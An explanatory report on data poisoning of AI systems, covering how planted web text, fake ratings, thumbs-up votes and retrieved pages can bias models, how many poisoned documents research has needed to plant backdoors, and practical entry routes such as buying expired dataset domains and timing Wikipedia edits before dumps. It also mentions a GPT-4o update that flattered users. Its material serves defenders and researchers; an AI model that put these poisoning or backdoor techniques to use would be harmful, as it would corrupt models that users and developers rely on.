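# Data Poisoning of Web-Scale Training Data and the Use of Fake Accounts to Bias AI Models

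## How does what people post and click end up in AI models?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing data that an AI model learns from so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as an attack by someone who controls part of the training data, but not necessarily the model, its code or the computers it runs on. The attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the developer collects data.

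That condition used to be hard to meet. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early attacks targeted image classifiers and similar programs that learned from small, curated datasets, and an attacker often had to alter examples too subtly for a human annotator to notice. Developers then moved to collections of billions of items scraped from the web, which nobody can check by hand. One estimate cited by NIST is that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) needs 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can't commission that much writing, so they take it from the public.

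What people post and do online reaches AI systems by four main routes: developers copy text and images into training sets, recommenders and search engines learn from clicks and likes, chatbot makers train on users' ratings of answers, and chatbots read web pages while they answer. A company that wanted AI systems to favour its unremarkable electric kettle could try any of the four, but it would need different resources for each.

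### Text and images copied into training sets

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from web crawls, which are automated copies of many web pages. Common Crawl, a large public crawl, accounts for 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Publishers of large image collections often release only a list of links with captions, because the pictures take up too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each developer downloads the pictures later from wherever the links then lead.

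Almost anyone can add text through this route. The kettle maker can put up a website, edit Wikipedia, or leave comments under recipes on other people's blogs. Graf and colleagues describe the stages a comment must pass through to reach the training data. The page has to accept it, the crawler has to capture it, the software that turns web pages into plain text has to keep it, and the page then has to pass filters for language, quality and duplication. The attacker controls hardly any of this and does not know which pages the crawler will visit, so the influence is probabilistic.

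This route is also slow, because nothing changes until a developer trains a new model on a crawl that postdates the comment. It is also the hardest of the four to undo. Deleting the comment doesn't remove it from copies already made of the page. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but Carlini and colleagues point out that if the site's periodic snapshot is taken before the revert, the vandalism stays in the version developers download. After training, there is no longer a separate record to delete, because the text has influenced parameters throughout the model. Any remedy starts with finding the bad examples. The sure remedy is then to retrain from scratch or from a saved state that predates them. Research on machine unlearning covers such retraining as well as methods that need less computation, which adjust the finished model to remove the influence of particular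 examples but offer weaker guarantees.

Researchers measure the size of such an attack by its poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. This rate depends heavily on whether one counts documents or words. The comments that Graf and colleagues used in their simulations averaged about 38 words. On a 1,000-word page, one such comment makes the whole document count as poisoned, though it is less than 4% of the text, so the rate is about 26 times higher when measured in documents than in words. In their training experiments, they counted tokens and tested rates as low as 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. A rate can also mislead because the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share. Graf and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor whatever the size of the model or its dataset.

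A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase in a question or a small patch on a picture. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, which makes the backdoor hard to find by ordinary testing. Someone has to supply the trigger, so NIST lists backdoors as attacks that need control over the later input as well as the training data. This makes them poorly suited to the kettle maker, since shoppers will not type a secret phrase. The company instead wants to plant a general preference that shows up whenever anyone asks about kettles.

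### Clicks, likes and ratings

A recommender predicts which items a user will want and shows those first. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard setup as a table with one row for each user and one column for each item. Each cell holds the rating that the user gave the item, say from 1 to 5, or a zero if there is none. The recommender predicts the missing ratings. One widely used method does this by working out which items are similar from the ratings they received, then recommends the unrated items with the highest predictions for each user.

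Each fake user adds a row to the table, and the attacker can fill that row with any scores. If the table has *n* genuine rows and the attacker controls *e* fake accounts, the poisoned table has *n + e* rows, and the poisoning rate, counted in users, is *e/(n + e)*. The kettle maker's fake customers would give the kettle five stars. They might also rate popular toasters highly, so that the system treats the two products as similar and recommends the kettle to people who like toasters.

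Many systems now rely less on star ratings than on engagement signals such as likes, shares, views and clicks. The social network X ranks posts with a model that uses a person's past likes, replies and shares to predict how likely they are to engage with each post, according to the trade publication PPC Land's report on code that X released in January 2026. Search engines also learn from user behaviour. An exhibit that the U.S. Department of Justice published from its antitrust case against Google lists clicks as one of three fundamental signals of a page's relevance, along with the links that point to the page and the words on it. "Clicks" there refers to how long people stayed on a page before they returned to the results. The court called such data the "raw material" that Google uses to improve its search, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral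 Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

Anyone who can open an account, or type a query and click on a result, can have a little influence on systems that learn from user activity. That influence can be fast on X, where the newer system processes engagement signals immediately, PPC Land reports, whereas posts on the older one could gain traction hours after publication. But Google trains Navboost, a part of its ranking that uses clicks, on 13 months of user data, according to the court opinion quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. A week of fake clicks on a page would therefore have to compete with more than a year of real ones.

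Undoing the damage is easier than with pretraining, at least in theory, because the platform can delete the fake accounts' interactions and recalculate. But some real users who see a promoted kettle will click on it or buy it. Those interactions are genuine, so they stay in the data after the fake ones are deleted.

### Ratings of a chatbot's answers

A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Developers teach it to do both in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In April 2025,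 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

To use this route, the kettle maker would have people ask the chatbot for shopping advice, approve every answer that names its kettle, and disapprove of answers that name a rival. If the developer trains the model on those votes, it may learn that users approve of answers naming that kettle, and may then mention the kettle to people who never voted.

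*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, which an outsider can influence by placing content on the web, from later stages, which require access to a later part of the pipeline. Rating buttons complicate this distinction because they give every user a little of that access. However, users can only choose among responses the model already produces, so they cannot promote a claim it never makes.

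Bad ratings affect a model when the next update that uses them is released. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. The effect can be reversed fairly quickly if somebody notices it. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them to a worrying degree, and OpenAI restored the previous version in about 24 hours. OpenAI's own training choices caused that problem, with no attacker involved. A rollback doesn't remove the stored ratings, however, so the effect can return in the next round of training unless the developer discards or discounts the bad ones.

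### Pages read while answering

The fourth route is retrieval poisoning, which means planting content that an AI system reads while answering, so as to change the answer without changing the model. Many chatbots now search the web or a private library when they receive a question, copy what they find into the model's input, and compose an answer from it. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Its main appeal is that it changes the information a system can use without retraining the model, and this appeals to attackers too. In this case, the kettle maker publishes a page that compares kettles and ranks its own first. When a shopper asks for a recommendation, the chatbot's search finds the page and the chatbot recommends that kettle.

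Anyone can try this by publishing a page or posting on a site that the search already ranks well. The effect can begin as soon as the search finds the page and ends when the page disappears from the results. Text on the page can also work as a command to the model that reads it because, as NIST observes, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

OpenAI and Anthropic each use separate programs for training and retrieval. One crawler collects material that may be used in training, another builds the search index, and a third program visits pages when a user's request requires it. Site owners can admit one and refuse another through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may visit, although OpenAI warns that these rules may not apply to visits prompted by a user. OpenAI applies changes to the search setting in about a day. Anthropic says it treats a block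 on its training crawler as a signal to exclude the site's future material, so the block does not cover pages it has already collected. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also honoured a general "no AI training" signal.

Crawling for search and crawling for training are not completely separate. If a site allows both uses, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both, so one page about kettles could affect an answer this week and a model next year. A shopper cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether it came from search or training. A rough test is to ask the same question with web search turned off. If the kettle drops out of the answer, the model probably got it from a page it found through search.

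### What the attacker wants

Promoting a product such as a kettle, or criticising a competitor's, is the mildest of three aims. The material used for it also looks the most like ordinary content, since the web is full of sincere praise for appliances. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of promotion with pairs of real companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They mixed text favouring one company into the pretraining data, then measured whether the trained model gave a higher probability to sentences favouring that company than to the same sentences with the names swapped.

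Another aim is to make a model produce hateful or false content, such as slurs, invented medical claims or a government's propaganda. Similar attacks break a model's safety training so that it helps with requests it should refuse. The remaining aim is to make the system worse, for example by making a recommender offer everyone things they don't want, or making a language model reply with nonsense whenever a certain topic comes up. Jia and colleagues call attacks on a recommender's overall performance "untargeted".

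Authors draw these boundaries differently. Graf and colleagues use two classes, one covering false claims and product recommendations and the other covering nonsense and broken safety training. The finer division is worth keeping because success at one aim is poor evidence of success at another. An attack that makes a model emit gibberish after a rare phrase does not also bias what the model says about a product, let alone an ethnic group.

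### Where fake accounts make the difference

A fake account is one whose operator hides who controls it, whether software or paid people run it. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when someone gains influence over a system by controlling many identities that the system counts as separate people. The term doesn't fit all four routes, because not all of them count people.

Pretraining mostly doesn't count accounts. A model learns from documents and tokens, so a hundred pages by one author can weigh as much as a hundred pages by a hundred authors, provided they get past the filters. Graf and colleagues therefore imagine a single operator who posts comments across the web with automated browsers. The operator may need accounts to get past a login or to replace ones that moderators ban, but the training process never counts them. The same is true of retrieval when the attacker owns the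 page.

Ratings are different because the table of users and items has one cell for each pair, so a customer who rates the kettle twice has still rated it once. If the kettle has 1,000 ratings that average 4.0 stars, one fake five-star rating raises the average by about a thousandth of a star. To reach 4.5, the company needs 1,000 fake accounts, as many as there are real reviewers. If the kettle has only ten ratings with the same average, ten accounts are enough. Real recommenders do more than take averages, but this is why Jia and colleagues measure an attacker's strength by the number of fake accounts and let each account rate any number of items. It is also why the price of an account matters much more to someone manipulating a recommender than to someone planting text.

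Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers fall between these two kinds of influence. One account can rate many answers, so its influence depends on whether the developer caps or discounts ratings from heavy voters. Forums such as Reddit combine both kinds. One person can write the post that praises the kettle, but it needs votes from many accounts to rise to where other readers, and perhaps a chatbot's search, will find it.

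## How many poisoned documents does it take to change a language model?

In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared, and the same number worked on models of very different sizes. Attacks that would be more useful to an attacker have required far more documents. In a later study, 250 documents had no effect in an attempt to make an AI agent run a malicious command, and the strongest result took about half a million documents. The number depends on the behaviour the attacker wants, the length of each document, and whether the researchers tested the model before or after post-training.

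### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when a model trains on more data. It held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. Researchers used to measure the poison needed as a percentage of the training data, which implies that large models are hard to poison because they train on more text. For example, an attacker who needs 0.1% of a trillion tokens has to plant a billion of them.

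They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much data, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, which produced 72 models.

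Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a large vocabulary. A model trained on enough of these documents will produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained, whereas a backdoor that defeats safety training can't be measured until the model has had some.

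The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens in a text. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity equals exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely options. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexities of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded.

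With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published curves with its summary. They show that at 250 documents the smallest model finished with a rise of about 240, roughly half that of the larger ones, while at 500 documents the four sizes were hard to tell apart. They also show that the backdoor started to appear in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models after training on only 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The team tested no number between 100 and 250, so the true minimum may be lower than 250.

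The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the whole attack used about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though its poisoning rate was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They tested only gibberish output, a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and did not show that the backdoor survives realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that, although the result makes poisoning more plausible, it does not establish that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

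The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, skipping the crawling and filtering that Graf and colleagues studied. An outsider would find it hardest to get documents through those steps. Anthropic argues that access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents they need does, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

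### Why a count may matter more than a share

A language model learns which text is likely to follow other text. If a trigger appears nowhere else on the web, the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence of what comes after it. Adding a billion sentences about gardening or tax law does little to weaken that association, because none of them show the trigger followed by something else. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

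They tested the idea on a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they resumed training Pythia from its halfway point, which was possible because the developers of this open 6.9-billion-parameter model had published saved copies from throughout its training. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack was similarly successful in runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the rate.

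The one exception came when poison made up a large part of each batch, the group of examples a model processes together before each adjustment to its parameters. The model then needed more poisoned examples in total. The team guesses that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments, so putting many poisoned examples in the same batch partly wastes them. If that is right, one enormous page might do less than the same text spread over many pages, unless the developer's software cuts the page up and scatters the pieces. In a related test, the team fed Pythia batches made entirely of poison. About four were enough whether the model had already seen 35,000 clean batches or 142,000, so the amount of clean data made little difference. But four of those batches hold some 4,000 examples, so concentrating the poison seems to have raised the number needed considerably.

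The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Each time, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the German switch work more than 80% of the time. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The number did depend on other factors, including the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. With the 1,000-example dataset, changing the learning rate shifted the number needed from 20 to 90.

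A year later, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, ran a close replication of the experiment, again in fine-tuning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that acts by running commands, to add a malicious action to its normal work when a trigger was present. Over 161 runs, they varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. As in Souly's study, the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the number needed was several times higher, and the range of clean data tested was much narrower. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed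 had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

Clean data still helped hide the backdoor in those runs. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that contained a particular first name. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written normally for other names, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the trigger name and to none of the prompts without it. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect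 was greatest when 30% of the data was poisoned, and there was no effect at 0% or 100%.

Their explanation is that if every training example involves both number lists and the trigger name, nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with the hidden German habit, and training tends to attach it to the task. Clean lists without the name rule out the task and leave only the name. A web-scale dataset already contains plenty of clean text that an attacker doesn't have to supply, so the finding matters mostly for defenders. Someone who tests a suspicious batch of fine-tuning data by itself may find it harmless, then mix it into a larger set where it is harmful.

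All of this evidence concerns backdoors, and the reasoning about triggers does not carry over easily to an attacker who doesn't use one, such as the kettle maker. The web is full of real kettle reviews that contradict its planted claim, and more genuine text about kettles means more evidence against that claim. The attacker's share of the text about kettles could therefore well matter, though not its share of the whole web. Souly and colleagues did not test this.

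### Does the poison survive post-training?

The public mostly uses models that have been through post-training, so a backdoor that disappears at that stage is of limited use to an attacker. A year before the 250-document study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning survives post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 100 million tokens. Most of it was chats between a user and an assistant, in formats borrowed from other companies' models because a real attacker would not know which format the developer planned to use.

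They tried four behaviours, with separate models for each:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed? | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Replying with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of replies |
| Repeating the private text in the prompt | Yes | Persisted, and leaked more than a hand-written attack in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Preferring one product, or one false fact, over the alternative | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |
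| Complying with dangerous requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The third behaviour, favouring one side of a comparison, is the one the kettle maker would care about. The team chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of facts, such as which of two mountains is taller, and wrote dialogues in which the assistant always took the chosen side. They then asked new questions about the same pairs and compared the probabilities that the model gave to an answer on each side. Poisoned models gave the planted side the higher probability more often than clean models did. This is a weaker test than reading what a chatbot writes unprompted, since a small shift in probability can change which side comes out higher. The attack also used a lot of text, about a million tokens for each of the 100 pairs if the team divided the poison evenly.

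The gibberish attack was the only one for which Zhang and colleagues looked for the lowest rate that still worked. It clearly survived post-training when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. Because they trained every model on the same amount of text, they could not tell whether the number of poisoned documents mattered or their share of the data, and they reported the result as a percentage. In tokens, it isn't far from Souly's later figure of 250 documents, which come to a bit less than half a million tokens.

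The failure of the fourth behaviour suggests why some poison lasts. Safety training contains many examples of a model refusing dangerous requests, so it works directly against a backdoor for compliance. It contains few about what to do after a strange string, or about which printer to buy. (The backdoor did leave a mark: with the trigger present, replies to dangerous requests often became incoherent.)

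Souly's team got a similar result when they tested their German backdoor against what they called simulated alignment, fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the planted behaviour. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning, 50 to 100 were enough to cut the rate sharply, though not to eliminate the backdoor. The test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to correct. However, Souly's team also cites 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models. Hubinger's team had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning, though, with far more control over the training than someone who posts on the web.

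### A backdoor in an agent

The best evidence that harmful behaviour can survive post-training comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a recent paper by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and made each into a command-running agent. Their clean post-training used the same two steps as Zhang's team, plus a third that rewarded the agent for solving tasks. The planted behaviour was to produce a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

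They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a family of ordinary file locations that would occur naturally on one targeted company's computers, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after training.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, but for only 10.5% with the rare one. On a single try, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The 32-try measure makes sense for an attacker who can wait, since a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, but it makes the attack look more reliable than it is on any one try. If every rare-trigger prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, around 40% of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries, so the successes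 must have clustered on a small set of vulnerable prompts. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of unpoisoned models.

Post-training exposed this backdoor more than it removed it. Right after pretraining, the backdoor worked on 30.2% of ordinary-trigger prompts in the 4-billion-parameter models, because the models had not yet learned to hold the kind of conversation in which the behaviour would show. Training on examples of good answers taught them this and raised the figure to 92.0%. The next two stages barely changed it.

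The effect depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some were sample conversations, much like Zhang's, in which an assistant encountered the trigger and gave the malicious command. The rest were ordinary technical writing, such as notes and forum answers, that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. The factual documents produced the 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training on clean conversations overwrites a habit of replying a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief about which command belongs with which file. This explanation also fits the pattern in Zhang's results, since nothing in ordinary safety training corrects a false belief about printers, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

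The attack also succeeded more often in larger models. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, although all three trained on the same number of tokens. Results for the middle model varied widely, from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they trained nothing above 4 billion parameters, and other work suggests that vulnerability doesn't always rise with size. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that backdoors which tilt a model's sentiment took hold at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but collapsed at 7 and 70 billion.

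### Why 250 is not a general threshold

The three pretraining studies use different units, which makes some of their results look further apart than they are and others closer. Hu's documents were about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 for Souly's. Zhang's team gave no document counts, so the table gives an estimated range, using Souly's document length for the low end and Hu's for the high end. The high end is probably more accurate because the dialogues in Zhang's study were brief.

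| Study and behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Documents | Share of tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish, 13B model | 420,000 | 250 | 0.00016% | Worked; measured before post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish, up to 7B | 1 million | 600 to 5,000 (estimate) | 0.001% | Survived post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues: product and factual bias, up to 7B | 100 million | 60,000 to 500,000 (estimate) | 0.1% | Survived post-training |
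| Hu and colleagues: malicious command, ordinary trigger, 4B | 100 million | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues: malicious command, rare trigger, 4B | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues: malicious command, ordinary trigger, 4B | 50,000 | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% |

Hu's team tried 250 documents in five runs, across three model sizes and both triggers, and the finished agent never produced the command. This doesn't quite refute Souly's earlier result, because Hu's 250 documents contained less than an eighth as much text. Hu's run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison, since it used slightly more poisoned text than Souly's did. Souly's models produced nonsense, while Hu's agent obeyed the trigger on only 1.4% of prompts. The runs still differ in model, wording and the stage at which the researchers measured success,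 but most of the gap probably comes from the behaviour being taught. Teaching a model to output random tokens is easy, because almost any collapse in the output counts as success. It is much harder to make a model produce an exact command in new situations after several rounds of further training.

The harder behaviour may not depend on a fixed number of poisoned documents. In one run, 50,000 documents in a 40-billion-token dataset gave the 1.7-billion-parameter agent a 20.8% success rate with the rare trigger. About ten times as many in a 100-billion-token dataset gave agents of the same size an average of 4.0%. The difference could arise because the poisoned share of the data matters more, but it could also be chance, since the first figure comes from a single run and results varied widely between seeds.

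Other recent experiments produced quite different numbers. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned samples gave a success rate of about 91%. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters sometimes learned a backdoor for tasks like those in their training data, but it never carried over to unfamiliar tasks, even when 10% of the training data was poisoned.

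The 250-document figure is therefore nearly irrelevant for the kettle maker, or for someone who wants a chatbot to repeat false medical claims. Zhang's result is a better guide to how much text it takes to plant a preference, and it suggests hundreds of thousands of words for each comparison. That estimate is based on a rate that worked, and Zhang's team did not look for the minimum.

### Poison that never contains the planted answer

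In all the pretraining attacks above, a developer who knew what to look for could search the training data for the trigger or the bad output. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that the planted answer need not appear in the data. The method is meant to protect datasets. The owner plants a secret prompt and response, and later checks whether somebody else's model has learned them.

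During training, each text pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called the gradient. The researchers first worked out which direction would teach a model the secret response. They then searched for other texts that push the parameters in nearly the same direction, by maximising the cosine similarity between the two gradients. The model trains only on these other texts, but its parameters move towards the secret response as if it had trained on that response directly.

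In tests on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to teach a model a secret. For the 360-million-parameter model, the poison made up 0.003% of 5 billion tokens, which is about 150,000 tokens, or roughly 290 passages of 512 tokens, many of them repeats. That number is similar to Souly's, but the standard of success was lower. The team counted a secret as learned if the right token was among the model's top predictions, up to 20 of them. That is enough to identify a stolen dataset but would not be enough to control what a chatbot tells people.

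The attacker also needs to know the target's tokenizer and general design, and to train a similar model first. The poisoned passages look like strings of random words, and an off-the-shelf quality filter marked all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secrets survive post-training.

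## Can an outsider get poisoned content into a web-scale training set?

Yes, but the odds depend heavily on the entry point. Most experiments described so far began with the poison already in the training data. An outsider has to get it there, and researchers have measured three ways to do so. Someone who buys the right expired web addresses can be sure of changing what later downloaders of some image datasets receive, unless the downloaders check the files. A carefully timed edit to English Wikipedia has about a 1 in 15 chance of ending up in the copy that developers download. A comment under a web page has about a 1 in 25 chance of passing an open dataset's filters, if the site's moderators leave it up and the crawler collects the page. Getting content in also doesn't guarantee that it will influence the finished model. When researchers trained models on comments that promoted one company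 over another, post-training removed most of the effect.

### Buying expired domains

When an image dataset is only a list of links, the pictures behind them can change after publication. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because someone who downloads the dataset later gets a different picture from the one its builder saw.

Registrants lease domain names, and when one stops paying, anyone can take over the domain. The new owner then controls every link in the dataset that points to it and can serve replacement pictures for as long as they pay the fee, so they don't need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

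To find out how much was for sale, Carlini's team looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, once in May 2022 and once in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was selling it. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, 0.71% of the pictures were on expired domains. Not all of those domains were for sale, but at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 pictures. The share on expired domains was higher in older lists, such as 6.48% in a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so some of its domains had expired by the day of its release, when an attacker could have bought 0.1% of the dataset for less than $1,000.

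The attack only matters if people still download from these lists. To check, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error to every request, and logged who made it. They counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90% of a dataset's links on the six domains and those links made up at least half of its requests there. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

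They then tested whether swapped pictures could change a model. The attacker can't alter the captions, because they are stored in the published list, but can choose which captions to exploit. To make a model mistake a certain photo for an apple, the attacker finds 1,000 captions that mention apples and whose pictures are on domains that can be bought, then serves the photo in place of all 1,000 pictures. The team simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an OpenCLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions. Swapping 1,000 pictures for each photo, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model give the attacker's chosen label for six of ten photos. In a second test, the same number of swaps made an image generator's safety filter flag nine of ten harmless pictures as sexual or otherwise unsafe.

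Both results come from a single trained model, and each attack changed how the model treated one photo. They don't show that it treated apples in general differently. The kettle maker might use this method to tie a photo of its kettle to captions about excellent kettles, if enough such captions belonged to expired domains.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had poisoned a dataset by buying domains it links to. They looked for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed since the dataset's release. In CC3M, a 2018 collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures, they found one such domain among those with more than ten pictures. Its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. They found none in LAION-400M, but more than 4 million domains there had at least one altered picture, and they inspected only a few thousand of them. That search ended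 in August 2022, so it can't rule out later attacks.

A simple defence is for the publisher to list a cryptographic hash beside each link. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one, so the downloader can discard every picture that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added hashes after Carlini's team warned them. The team also added an option to check hashes to the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they had logged.

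A hash check rejects any picture that has changed, whether an attacker replaced it or the website merely resized it. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would therefore leave only a third of the original dataset, to prevent an attack that nobody has been caught making. It isn't surprising that checking remained optional, or that three datasets published after the warning had no hashes. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep more pictures, but an attacker can alter a picture without changing that kind of fingerprint.

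### Editing Wikipedia just before a copy

Attackers can exploit the way developers collect Wikipedia's text. The site forbids crawling its live pages and instead offers periodic copies called dumps. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large open training set, took its Wikipedia text from the official dumps of March 2025, including the talk pages where editors discuss articles. A dump can preserve vandalism that editors soon revert, so an attacker can try to edit an article just before the software copies it, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

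In 2022, making a dump, or copy, of English Wikipedia took most of a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so an article copied five hours into one dump would be copied about five hours into the next. The site published the start time of the dump. The predicted time for an article is therefore *t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*s* − *s*₀), where *t*₀ is the start of the new dump, *s*₀ is the start of the previous one, and *s* is when the article was copied in the previous one.

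The dumps don't record *s*, but the edit history shows that it fell between the last edit included in the dump and the first one left out. Because the software processed articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval further. Most of the team's predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time, which was uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average.

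The attacker then has to make the edit before the software copies the article, but not so early that someone reverts it first. About 32% of the reverts that the team timed took more than an hour, so the timing doesn't have to be exact. For each article, the team estimated the probability that a planted edit would still be there at copying time, and set it to zero if the edit would have come too late. They averaged this over all articles and tried different lead times. With the best one, 6.5% of the edits would have ended up in the dump.

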